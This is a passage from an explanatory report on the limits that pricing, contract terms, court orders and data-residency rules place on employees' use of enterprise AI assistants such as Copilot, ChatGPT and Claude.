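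Those are ceilings, and actual costs may be much lower. Millward's *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* (2026) gives Microsoft's example of what a user could do with 4,000 credits in a month: 12 sessions of meeting preparation, inbox sorting and sales reviews, two responses to requests for proposals and a pitch deck. Those 15 tasks average about 267 credits, or $2.67, each. Ten tasks at that price would cost $27, slightly less than the seat. The same budget line might therefore come to $27 or $70, and the manager who approves it won't know which until the work is done.

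Even at the $7 ceiling, a task pays for itself if it saves seven minutes of labour at $60 an hour. Employers are more likely to worry about the total bill, which grows with every task and every user unless someone limits it.

Microsoft has twice delayed a plan to turn on usage-based billing by default for new Copilot Business licences. It moved the start from 2 November 2026 to 1 December, and then to between January and March 2027, citing feedback from resellers, to give them longer to prepare. Each user will have a default limit of 4,000 credits, about $40 a month, which the reseller can change. If the reseller sets the limit to zero, the customer pays nothing extra but loses Cowork, because Microsoft sells it only through usage-based billing.

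Among the large providers, Anthropic has gone furthest in charging by use. According to its *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, new Enterprise customers pay a seat fee that includes no use. They pay extra for every token (a short piece of text, often part of a word), at the same rates as software developers. Customers who want all processing to stay in the United States pay 10% more for recent models. Runbear, a software vendor, estimates that a team of 100 would spend $2,200 to $4,400 a month on seats and tokens with the mid-range model Claude Sonnet 5.5. That is $22 to $44 a person, so a light user would cost less than a Copilot seat and a heavier user would cost more.

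OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* describes a mix of per-seat allowances and credits. On the Business plan, each seat comes with an allowance, and a user who exhausts it can draw on credits if the employer has bought any. On Enterprise contracts that use credits, all users draw on a shared pool of them for advanced features, but core features such as search and file upload don't require credits.

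### Limits for people who already have a seat

With usage-based billing, an employer can ration access a second time by limiting how much seat holders spend. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all let administrators do this. Microsoft offers budgets for the whole organisation and for groups, and caps for individual users. OpenAI Enterprise has no limit on extra spending by default, but if an owner sets the limit to zero, new requests that need credits are blocked once the shared pool is empty. On Anthropic's self-serve plan, everyone draws on one prepaid balance, and when it runs out, the whole organisation loses access until someone buys more. In principle, one analyst running an agent on an archive of old claims could use up the balance and leave 199 colleagues without an assistant.

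Anthropic also gives administrators a dashboard that counts the people currently locked out by a spending limit and totals the "member-days lost" that month. If 20 of the insurer's users reached their limits five days before the month ended, the total would be 100. Anthropic presumably built this because customers reach their limits often enough to want it. But the total excludes anyone whose limit is zero, and one firm's dashboard can't show how common the problem is at other firms.

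Usage limits can also decide which model people use. Topedia Blog's *Copilot Premium users can keep using AI models after reaching their limit* (2026) describes a change that Microsoft is rolling out to Copilot Chat, Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Previously, seat holders lost access to a model once they used up their allowance for it. Now they can keep using it on credits if their employer has set up usage-based billing. Otherwise they have to use Auto, which picks the model according to accuracy, speed and cost. Models that staff aren't allowed to use will also appear greyed out in the menu, which Topedia Blog takes to be a sales technique.

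Few people may notice the model limits. Microsoft says that most users never reach them, and 90% of Copilot queries already went through Auto in the quarter to September. The limits probably matter most to the minority who use Copilot heavily, who may also benefit most from it.

### Do meters lead to rationing?

As Millward reports, Nicole Herskowitz, a Microsoft vice president, argues that charging per task may lead employers to limit AI to some of their staff. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument. It charges $30 per seat, while Anthropic and OpenAI charge $20, and it defends the difference by claiming that 15 everyday tasks included in its licence could lead to extra charges from the other two. Microsoft is also adding usage-based charges. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts in April that any product it sells per user "will become a per-user and usage business".

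The argument for flat fees still has some merit. With a flat fee, one more letter costs nothing extra, so the analyst can try the assistant on a doubtful case without worrying about the price. People learn what a tool is good for partly by trying it on tasks it can't do. Paying per use discourages that, especially if a manager reviews each person's spending.

But a flat fee also limits access, because it costs as much for someone who uses AI twice a month as for someone who uses it all day. Suppose that summarising a letter takes 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. At the prices Runbear lists for Sonnet 5.5, $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, each summary costs 1.5 cents. An analyst who summarises 200 letters a month would use $3 of tokens, and a colleague who summarises ten would use 15 cents. With 200 such analysts and 800 such colleagues, the insurer would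 pay $720 a month for tokens, compared with $30,000 for Copilot seats. Real use would cost more, since long conversations and attached files take many more tokens, but it would have to cost more than 40 times as much to match the price of the seats.

The saving depends on there being no seat fee. If the insurer bought Claude Enterprise for everyone, it would pay $20,000 a month in seat fees even if nobody used it, and the occasional users would again look like poor value. Google's pay-as-you-go edition of Gemini Enterprise comes closer to charging only for use. eWeek's *Google Targets AI Sticker Shock* found that the edition's token charges may be much lower than seat prices for limited or occasional use, though the advantage shrinks as agents do more of the work. The comparison left out memory, computing and storage, which Google may also bill for.

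Microsoft's warning therefore applies better to agents than to chat. For simple tasks, charging only by use would let an employer give everyone the tool for very little, so the seat price is the greater obstacle. With agents, a single user can run up a bill larger than the seat fee, so a cautious employer will want a cap, and Microsoft itself charges for agents by use. Seat prices mostly limit how many employees use AI, while usage charges mostly limit how much each of them does with it. Customers are still willing to pay by use. The number using Copilot credits grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September, though Microsoft didn't say from what level.

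Under metered pricing, employers also pay more for better models. Claude Fable 5.2 costs four times as much per token as Sonnet 5.5, so a monthly cap of $10 would buy the analyst about 670 letter summaries from Sonnet but only about 170 from Fable. The cheaper model may do just as well on routine letters, but the cap would also steer staff away from the models that have improved most when they have harder work to do. However, customers who pay by use benefit as soon as a provider cuts its prices. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than the previous version, while the list price of a Copilot seat was $30 in both April and December 2026.

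## Which contract terms limit what staff may do with AI?

The contract that comes with an AI licence sets out who may train on the data, who may read it and who pays if something goes wrong. Consumer contracts give an employer little protection, and Anthropic's European consumer contract forbids business use. Business contracts protect employers much better, but they make the employer responsible for having the right to enter every document into the tool. That condition can be hard to meet, because most employers have made promises to publishers, clients or software companies.

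### What the providers promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's *Services Agreement* govern business accounts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) govern individual accounts outside Europe. The OpenAI business column below follows the May 2025 agreement, but ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates a newer version to December 2025.

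| Clause | Consumer accounts | OpenAI business accounts | Anthropic business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on inputs | Allowed unless the user opts out | Only if the customer explicitly agrees | Forbidden |
| Duty of confidentiality | None in the terms | Yes | Yes, expressly covering inputs and outputs |
| Owner of outputs | The user | The customer | The customer |
| Defence against copyright claims over outputs | None | For Enterprise and API customers | For paid use |
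| Limit on the provider's liability | 6 or 12 months' fees, or $100 if that is more | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | 12 months' fees, with exceptions |

Anthropic's opt-out, like OpenAI's, has exceptions. Anthropic still trains on chats that a user rates and on material it flags for safety review.

A ban on training doesn't stop the provider's employees from reading the data. OpenAI may use business content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and Anthropic may share it with employees, agents and advisers who need to know it. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, a machine-written summary of OpenAI's commitments, says access is limited to a small group of authorised employees with specific reasons.

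The contracts normally limit how much a customer can recover if the supplier breaches its duty of confidentiality. If Anthropic leaked the hypothetical insurer's claims files, its standard terms would limit its liability to the previous 12 months' fees and exclude indirect losses, such as lost business. With 200 Enterprise seats at $20 a month, the limit would be $48,000 plus the year's usage fees. OpenAI's agreement lets customers claim indirect losses for a breach of confidentiality, but normally within a similar limit. A leak of medical reports could easily cost the insurer more than these limits.

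Ownership of outputs causes fewer problems, since both providers give it to the user on every kind of account. However, OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, limit ChatGPT's spoken output to non-commercial use. A marketing team could therefore publish a script that ChatGPT wrote but not a recording of ChatGPT reading it.

The copyright promises have more gaps. OpenAI defends ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers against claims over outputs, but not customers on the smaller ChatGPT Business plan. The promise also lapses if the customer modified the output or combined it with another company's product. That could exclude an analyst who edits a draft in Word before sending it, as most employers want their staff to do. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower, since it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the modification. Few people will sue over a routine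 letter, but the difference could matter to a department that publishes reports or advertisements.

Consumer terms also restrict what people may use AI for. Under OpenAI's terms outside Europe, users must not rely on output about a person for decisions that have a legal or material effect on that person, such as insurance or employment decisions. A US claims analyst with a personal account could ask ChatGPT to summarise a customer's letter, but could not use the summary to refuse the claim.

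The European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* is stricter still. Users agree not to use the service for any commercial or business purpose. The insurer's analyst would therefore breach the terms by summarising even a published guide to flood claims, whatever the insurer's own rules allowed. (How many employees use consumer accounts for work anyway is a separate question.)

Business customers face fewer restrictions of this kind, though both providers forbid them from training competing models on outputs. Anthropic also limits use to the countries and regions it supports, so a multinational may not be able to give every office the same tool. Clauses on where the provider processes data also limit use.

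An employer that has checked these terms may have to check them again, because providers can change them. Anthropic can change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice. ConductAtlas' *API Data Retention and Zero Data Retention Option* counted 27 changes to OpenAI's documents in 30 days. Some changes don't matter, such as one ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026 that removed two words from a page header, but someone has to read each change to know whether it does.

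### Retention and the New York Times order

A provider can hand over only data it still has, so retention terms affect what a court or an opponent in a lawsuit can obtain. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT keeps business users' chats by default until the users delete them. Enterprise workspace owners can set a shorter period, with a minimum of 90 days. OpenAI lists control over retention as a feature of the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans, but not of ChatGPT Business.

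According to Slack's listing for OpenAI's app, OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. In 2025 this exception began to apply to most ChatGPT accounts.

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other publishers argued that deleted chats might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store their inputs and outputs.

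ChatGPT Team was a business plan, which OpenAI has since renamed ChatGPT Business. A firm of 20 people on this plan could have had a contract, a promise that OpenAI would not train on its chats, and a policy of deleting those chats every week, and OpenAI would still have had to keep the chats, as it did for free accounts.

OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices, but District Judge Sidney Stein left it in place. In October 2025 the court approved an agreement that ended the general duty to keep new chats as of 26 September. OpenAI returned to its usual deletion periods but had to keep the logs it had already saved. The court also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026.

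Zero retention is the strongest protection against an order of this kind, because it leaves nothing to preserve. OpenAI offers it only to qualifying organisations that use the API. An insurer that wanted it for its analysts would have to build its own chat tool or buy one from a company that had a zero-retention agreement with OpenAI.

### What Heppner decided about privilege

In US law, attorney-client privilege generally protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer from disclosure. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, considered whether this privilege extends to a defendant's exchanges with a publicly available AI tool. He knew of no earlier case on the point.

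Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on a possible defence after learning that he was the target of an investigation. His lawyers had not told him to do this. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, and his lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because he had written them to talk to counsel and later shared them.

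Rakoff rejected the claim mainly because Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough by itself. He also found that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and outputs, used them for training and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators. He quoted Stein's 5 January ruling that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats that they voluntarily give to a public AI platform and that the platform keeps in the ordinary course of business.

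The opinion may overstate what it says about training. Rakoff cited the February 2025 privacy policy. According to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, until new terms took effect that September, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users turned on a setting that allowed it. But Anthropic's right to disclose data did not depend on that setting.

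The third reason, which Rakoff called a closer question, was that Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude. If his lawyers had directed him to use it, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. The separate protection for material prepared for litigation did not apply either, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

A footnote may matter most to employers. Heppner's lawyers suggested that some of what he typed had come from them. Rakoff replied that even if this information had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. By the same reasoning, if a US claims handler pasted a company lawyer's memo into a personal AI account, an opponent might later be able to demand it.

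The outcome for a business account is less clear. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) notes that Heppner used the consumer version. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that courts may treat business tools with confidentiality terms differently, and adds that another court, in Warner v. Gilbarco, protected material that a party had prepared with AI. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) also rejects the view that using AI automatically gives up privilege. A contract like Anthropic's commercial terms would weaken Rakoff's second reason but not the first, because a chat with Claude would still not be a chat with a lawyer. Other judges are also free to disagree with Rakoff, who himself declined to follow an earlier decision from the same district on material prepared for litigation.

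### Promises to publishers, clients and patients

Both business contracts make the customer guarantee that it has all the rights and permissions needed to submit its inputs. If a third party sues the provider over those inputs, the customer has to defend the provider. An employer therefore can't treat the provider's approval of a use as permission from the document's owner.

Publishers and data vendors are the most common owners of licensed material. A subscription to a trade journal or a database of repair costs usually lets staff read the material but may not let them copy it into an AI tool. Some licences forbid this, and others allow it for a fee. The Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses published works to companies on behalf of many publishers, added certain internal uses of AI to its annual licence in 2024. AI assistants that search files make such licences harder to follow, because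 they may use a licensed report that someone saved in a shared folder, even if nobody pasted it in.

Obligations to clients also limit how professional firms can use AI. In its Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advised lawyers to obtain a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into an AI tool that learns from its inputs, and said that a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. A business account that does not train on the firm's inputs avoids much of this problem, but clients of law and consulting firms can still write their own limits into their contracts. An employee may then be allowed to use an approved tool for one client but not for another.

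In lawsuits, courts impose similar limits through protective orders, which restrict what each side may do with the other's confidential documents. *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point* (Smith, 2026) describes a US ruling that let parties put such documents into an AI tool only if a contract barred the provider from training on them. A consumer account would probably fail this test even with training turned off, because the opt-out has exceptions. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) reports that another court banned the use of open AI tools on any material exchanged in the case, whether or not it was confidential, but allowed closed ones. Smith writes for Everlaw, which sells AI tools for reviewing legal documents and benefits if courts require closed systems.

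*Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a ruling of 2 December 2026 that applied such an order to an AI agent. Alan Tillman, who was representing himself in a trademark case brought by Airbnb, gave OpenAI's Codex access to a folder containing the company's confidential files. The protective order required him first to certify in writing safeguards for deletion, access and security. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive, but Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland held that giving the program access counted as submitting them. Other courts may read their orders differently, but a firm that connects an agent to its document store would be unwise to rely on Tillman's argument.

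Under the US health privacy law HIPAA, a hospital must sign a business associate agreement with any outside company that handles identifiable patient data for it. The agreement requires the company to protect the data and limits what the company may do with it. OpenAI's business terms forbid customers to enter patient data until they have signed its healthcare addendum, and after that they may use only the services designed for such data. A nurse at a hospital with an ordinary ChatGPT Business plan could therefore use it to draft a staff rota but not to summarise a patient's notes.

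Some limits still apply after a customer signs the addendum. OpenAI tells customers not to use ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse medical images, heart traces or genomic sequences. A hospital could therefore permit the tool for discharge letters but would need another tool to analyse X-rays.

### Limits set by other software companies

An employer may own its messages and customer records but depend on another company's software to reach them. AI tools read this data through an API, and the company that runs the API decides who may use it, how fast and at what price.

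Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, tightened its API terms on 29 May 2025. It banned bulk export of data through the API and the use of that data to train large language models. It also limited how fast commercial apps not approved for its Marketplace could read conversations, starting with new apps and installations. These apps may make one request a minute, for up to 15 messages.

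At that rate, an app can read 21,600 messages a day. An AI search tool would take about 46 days to read a company's archive of a million messages, not counting new ones. Under the previous limits of about 50 requests a minute, with up to 999 messages in each, the same job could have taken about 20 minutes.

The change was a particular problem for companies such as Glean, whose product copies a customer's data from many programs into one searchable index. Glean told its customers that the new terms would restrict their ability to use their own data with the AI platform of their choice. Slack offered another method, in which an outside app searches Slack when a user asks a question and does not keep a copy of the data.

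Slack said the change would protect customers' data, and this argument has some merit. Messages can also leak from an index held by another company, and the index may still contain a message that someone has since deleted or made private. Bulk reading puts a load on Slack's servers, and a customer might not know if an app developer used its messages for training. Live search deals with most of these problems.

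But Salesforce also sells AI search and agents that compete with the apps it restricted. Load seems a weak explanation for the limit, because Slack exempted apps that customers build for their own use, which can read just as much. Security doesn't fully explain it either, because the limit depends on whether Slack has approved an app, not on whether the app keeps a copy of what it reads. Slack hasn't shut out every rival, though, and lists an app from OpenAI, for example. The change looks like a mix of reasonable protection and commercial advantage, and it gives Slack a say in which AI tools its customers can use well.

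Fees can have the same effect as speed limits. In March 2025 Celonis, a German company that makes software for analysing business processes, sued SAP in a US federal court, alleging that SAP was using fees and restrictions on extracting data to push customers towards its own competing product. SAP disputes this. The case is not specifically about generative AI, but an AI agent that needs orders and invoices from SAP's software has to get them from the same systems.

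Even when the software company allows a connector, the AI provider's promises cover only its own service. OpenAI accepts no responsibility for data once ChatGPT has sent it to another company's app, where that company's terms apply. If the insurer connected ChatGPT to a claims database, a translation service and a calendar, it would have four sets of terms to read.

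## How do rules on data location limit the choice of tools?

Many European employers want personal data to stay in Europe, though EU law doesn't require it, and this preference has kept some of them from using newer AI models. Microsoft first offered Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot in September 2025. European customers could switch them on if they accepted processing outside Europe, but those who insisted on processing in Europe have had to wait until December 2026.

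### What "data residency" can mean

Suppose the claims analyst at the hypothetical insurer asks Copilot to summarise a customer's letter about a back injury. The insurer requires customer data to stay in Europe, and whether the analyst has broken that rule depends on what "stay" means.

Data location could mean where Microsoft stores the letter and the summary after the analyst closes the window. For a European customer, that is normally a data centre in the EU or in a European Free Trade Association country, such as Norway or Switzerland.

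A provider may run its model in a different place from where it stores data. Running the model to summarise a letter, a step engineers call inference, requires the text in readable form, even if the provider encrypts the connection and the stored copy. The provider could store the letter in Dublin and run inference in Virginia without breaking a promise about storage.

A provider's staff may also be able to reach the data from abroad. Microsoft's EU Data Boundary has an exception for remote access by personnel outside it, so an engineer in the US might open a file stored in Dublin to repair a fault. Under EU law, such access can count as a transfer even though the file stays in Dublin.

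Last, a court may be able to order the provider to hand over the letter. This is the question of data sovereignty, and the answer depends mainly on which countries have power over the company, and much less on where the server is.

A promise about storage does not cover the other three matters. The insurer could control all four by running an openly available model on its own servers, but it would then have to maintain the system itself.

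### What EU law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). An insurer can still send a letter containing personal data outside the area if it first has a legal basis for the transfer.

The simplest basis is an adequacy decision, which the European Commission makes when it finds that a country offers an "essentially equivalent" level of data protection, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains. Employers can then send data there without making their own assessment of the country's laws.

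Where no adequacy decision applies, employers mostly use standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved terms in which the recipient promises to follow European rules. A contract can't bind a foreign government, so since a 2020 ruling by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, the sender must also do a transfer assessment. The insurer would record what data goes to which company, which foreign laws could force that company to disclose it, and whether extra safeguards would prevent disclosure. Encryption is the usual safeguard for backups, but it helps less with AI because the model has to process unencrypted text.

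The GDPR also permits transfers that a particular task requires, such as booking a hotel abroad. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy group, this exception doesn't cover routine outsourcing to US cloud companies.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, insurers' and banks' contracts with technology suppliers must also state the countries or regions where the supplier stores and processes data. The supplier must give notice before changing these locations. Insurers and banks may still choose locations in the US.

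### How secure is the EU–US framework?

The Commission's adequacy decision for the US, dated 10 July 2023, covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework and publicly committed to its rules. More than 3,700 had done so by November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The Federal Trade Commission enforces the companies' commitments, and a Data Protection Review Court hears complaints about US surveillance.

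The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. In both cases it found that US surveillance practices fell short of EU standards on privacy and redress, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the current framework too. The court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It reasoned that US protection must be substantially equivalent to Europe's but need not be identical, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025). Latombe appealed on 31 October, and the Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

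*Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets out four grounds of appeal. Latombe argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges leave them too dependent on the government, and that the court isn't a tribunal established by law. The other two grounds concern bulk surveillance. US agencies can carry it out without prior approval from an independent authority, and the president can update its permitted purposes in secret.

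A US ruling has since given critics another argument. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will (Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*). EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection, and noyb counts 259 places where the adequacy decision relies on the FTC. Talus wrote to the Commission on behalf of Europe's data protection regulators (2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). According to the law firm Hunton, Talus asked the Commission to examine whether the ruling affects the framework's validity.

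US and EU officials defended the framework at a conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who runs it at the US Department of Commerce, said the FTC can still police companies' commitments. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side, not government access to data. Propp and Swire likewise argue that the ruling leaves the system for surveillance complaints intact. Greenstein's answer seems incomplete because it doesn't address the objection that the FTC may no longer be independent.

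Latombe's appeal may not settle this point, because the General Court judged the framework on the facts as they stood in 2023 (Verfassungsblog, 2026), well before the Supreme Court's ruling. noyb has been preparing its own challenge and expects such a case to take two to three years.

The adequacy decision remains in force unless the Commission revokes it or the Court of Justice annuls it, as the law firm Heuking (2026) points out. The insurer can therefore rely on it today. Employers that use standard clauses are in a less certain position because they have to judge US law for themselves. noyb argues that they must redo their assessments now, and WSGR Data Advisor (2026) also says the ruling may affect them, but Klingvall disagrees.

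Employers also have some reason to prepare for a sudden change, because the Court of Justice allowed no grace period when it struck down Privacy Shield.

### US orders for data stored in Europe

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute over a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. It requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. The authorities still need a warrant, subpoena or other legal order, but Microsoft would have to comply with one even if it stored the analyst's letter in Dublin instead of Virginia.

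The GDPR doesn't recognise a foreign court's order to hand over personal data unless an international agreement supports the order, so a provider may be unable to obey both legal systems.

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French approval. Carniaux could not guarantee that, but added that such a transfer had never happened. The insurer would therefore still face a legal risk if it stored its data in Europe, though that risk is probably small for an ordinary injury claim.

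### Laws and buyers that demand more

Some countries require companies to store data within their borders. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires this of operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle large volumes of personal information. Under rules from March 2024, other companies can send ordinary personal data abroad without any filing if it covers fewer than 100,000 people a year. They need a government security assessment if they export data on more than a million people, or sensitive data on 10,000 or more.

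Medical details count as sensitive, so if the insurer had a Chinese subsidiary that received 10,000 injury claims a year, it would need official approval to send them all to a model in Europe, even if its contract with the provider allowed it. It would probably use a Chinese model instead, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supports customers in China.

Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store their transaction data only in India. They may process it abroad, but must then bring it back and delete the foreign copy within a day. A company would break this rule if it entered the data into an AI tool that ran in the US and kept prompts for 30 days, but might not if the tool kept nothing.

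In Europe, stricter demands often come from the buyer. The French government's SecNumCloud certificate, for example, requires more than location in France. It also limits non-European ownership of the cloud provider, to protect the data from foreign law.

Microsoft's boundary is also a contractual promise rather than a legal minimum. Lamanna (2026), in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, writes that it goes beyond current regulatory requirements, although Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* (2026) describes it as Microsoft's way of complying with European law. Lamanna runs Copilot at Microsoft and has an interest in presenting the boundary as generous, but the GDPR's transfer rules support Lamanna's claim.

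Customers can still treat the EU Data Boundary as essential. Quickenden (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Brings Claude Inside the EU Data Boundary before NYE!*, reports getting questions about Claude and the boundary every week, and thinks Claude's inclusion matters most to government, local councils and heavily regulated industries. This is one blogger's experience, but it fits the caution that insurers and banks report.

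### What the providers promise

The large providers all offer some control over location, though on different terms.

| Provider | Regional option | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Storage and processing in the EU and EFTA | No extra charge for eligible customers; exceptions for peak load and some Claude models |
| OpenAI | Storage in ten countries or regions; processing in the US or Europe | Not on ChatGPT Business; customers must opt in to regional processing |
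| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise | Processing only in the US | 10% surcharge on recent models |
| Google Cloud | Processing in a chosen region for supported models | No such guarantee if the customer uses the global endpoint |

Anthropic's US-only option suits an American agency but doesn't help the European insurer. Amazon's and Google's clouds have run some Claude models in European data centres since 2024, so a company that builds its own chat tool has been able to run them there. An employee who only has Copilot can't use Claude this way.

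Microsoft's own cloud did not solve the data location problem either. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Claude had no European data zone on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers. Automatic safeguards could also flag a prompt for review by Anthropic's staff, and that review might send the text outside Microsoft's cloud.

Microsoft makes narrower promises for single countries. It offers local data storage in 27 countries, but local Copilot processing in fewer. Topedia Blog's *Reminder* (2026) lists Australia, the UK, India and Japan as the first to get local processing, at the end of 2025. Microsoft promises this processing only "under normal operations".

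A regional option may also come with less capacity. Jurjans (2026), in *Azure OpenAI EU Data Zone*, warns that choosing European processing for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud doesn't reserve computing power. He describes starting with a quota of zero. Jurjans's company sells AI services, and one firm's experience doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Claude and the EU Data Boundary

Microsoft has changed the position of Claude in Copilot several times since it introduced the models.

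| Date | What changed for European customers |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude became available in some Copilot features, for customers who opted in |
| 7 January 2026 | Claude came on by default in most of the world, but not in the EU, EFTA or UK |
| 17 April 2026 | Microsoft could start running Copilot requests outside the boundary at peak load |
| 4 May 2026 | Claude came on by default in Excel and PowerPoint, with processing outside the boundary |
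| 5 November 2026 | Microsoft promised to process Claude requests inside the boundary by the end of the year |
| 9 December 2026 | Claude is due to come on by default for customers who haven't made a choice |

*Microsoft 365 Copilot to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (McCann, 2025) reported that, at first, customers who wanted Claude had to accept Anthropic's own commercial terms. In January, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's terms. European customers who had already opted in had to opt in again.

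Berry (2026) noted in *Data Risks* that, under the new contract, Microsoft still sent the data to Anthropic's data centres, which were mostly on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

In May, Microsoft loosened its default setting for Claude in office software. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces a notice that Claude would be on by default in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow in the summer. In a later notice, Microsoft said Claude would be off by default in Word for customers in the EU, EFTA and UK. The two notices are hard to reconcile, and an analyst may have had Claude in Excel but not in Word under the same licence.

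When Lamanna announced the move into the boundary on 5 November, the main Claude setting was still off by default in the EU and EFTA. Within ten days, Microsoft told administrators that this would change. According to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026), Microsoft will turn Claude on for all users on 9 December where the administrator has not changed the setting, but will leave it off where the administrator has explicitly refused.

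Microsoft is withdrawing the option to limit Claude to Word, Excel and PowerPoint, so customers who had chosen it will also move to "All users" unless they choose otherwise. *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (erik365.blog, 2026) advises them to review the setting before the deadline. Topedia Blog says only that the move into the boundary is "starting in December", so the insurer should also check that its own processing has moved before relying on the new default.

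Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that Anthropic will process UK customers' data in the US, since the European data boundary doesn't cover the UK. Claude will be on unless an administrator turns it off.

The change also leaves out Anthropic's most advanced models. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stay off by default everywhere because Anthropic requires data from their use to be kept, mostly for up to 30 days. Anthropic stores that data itself, where Microsoft's customer agreement does not protect it. Fable 5.2 presumably falls under the same rule. If so, a European employer that insists on Microsoft's data terms will soon be able to use Claude in Copilot, but not Fable 5.2, which did about twice as well as Claude Opus 5.5 on freelance projects.

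Requests to Copilot can also leave the region when demand is high. Under a setting called flex routing, Microsoft may then run inference in the US, Canada or Australia. Office 365 IT Pros attributes this to shortages of computing chips in Europe at busy times. Microsoft turned the setting on by default for eligible organisations that joined after 25 March 2026. itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA* reproduces a notice of the same default sent to some existing customers.

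Stored data stays in Europe under flex routing, except for limited data that Microsoft has pseudonymised, for example by replacing names with codes. Administrators can opt out, which keeps inference inside the boundary even at peak times, though the change may take up to a week to take effect. An insurer that checked only the Claude setting could miss the flex routing setting.

### How long is the wait?

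No one seems to have systematically measured how much later AI features reach customers who need regional processing, but release dates give a few examples.

| Product | First release | Regional version | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Copilot, processing in the EU | September 2025 | December 2026 | About 15 months |
| Claude in Copilot, on by default in the EU | January 2026 | December 2026 | 11 months |
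| Microsoft 365 Copilot, processing in the UK | November 2023 | End of 2025 | About 2 years |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, storage in Europe | August 2023 | February 2025 | About 17 months |

The lags in these well-known cases are probably longer than average, because people seldom write about features that arrive everywhere at once. Claude in Copilot was available from the start to European employers that accepted US processing, so their access lag depended only on their own checks. For employers that insisted on the boundary, the lag was at least 15 months.

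The two delays can overlap. If the insurer spends four months approving Claude while it waits for European processing, it loses 15 months in total. If it starts the review only after the regional version arrives, it loses 19 months.

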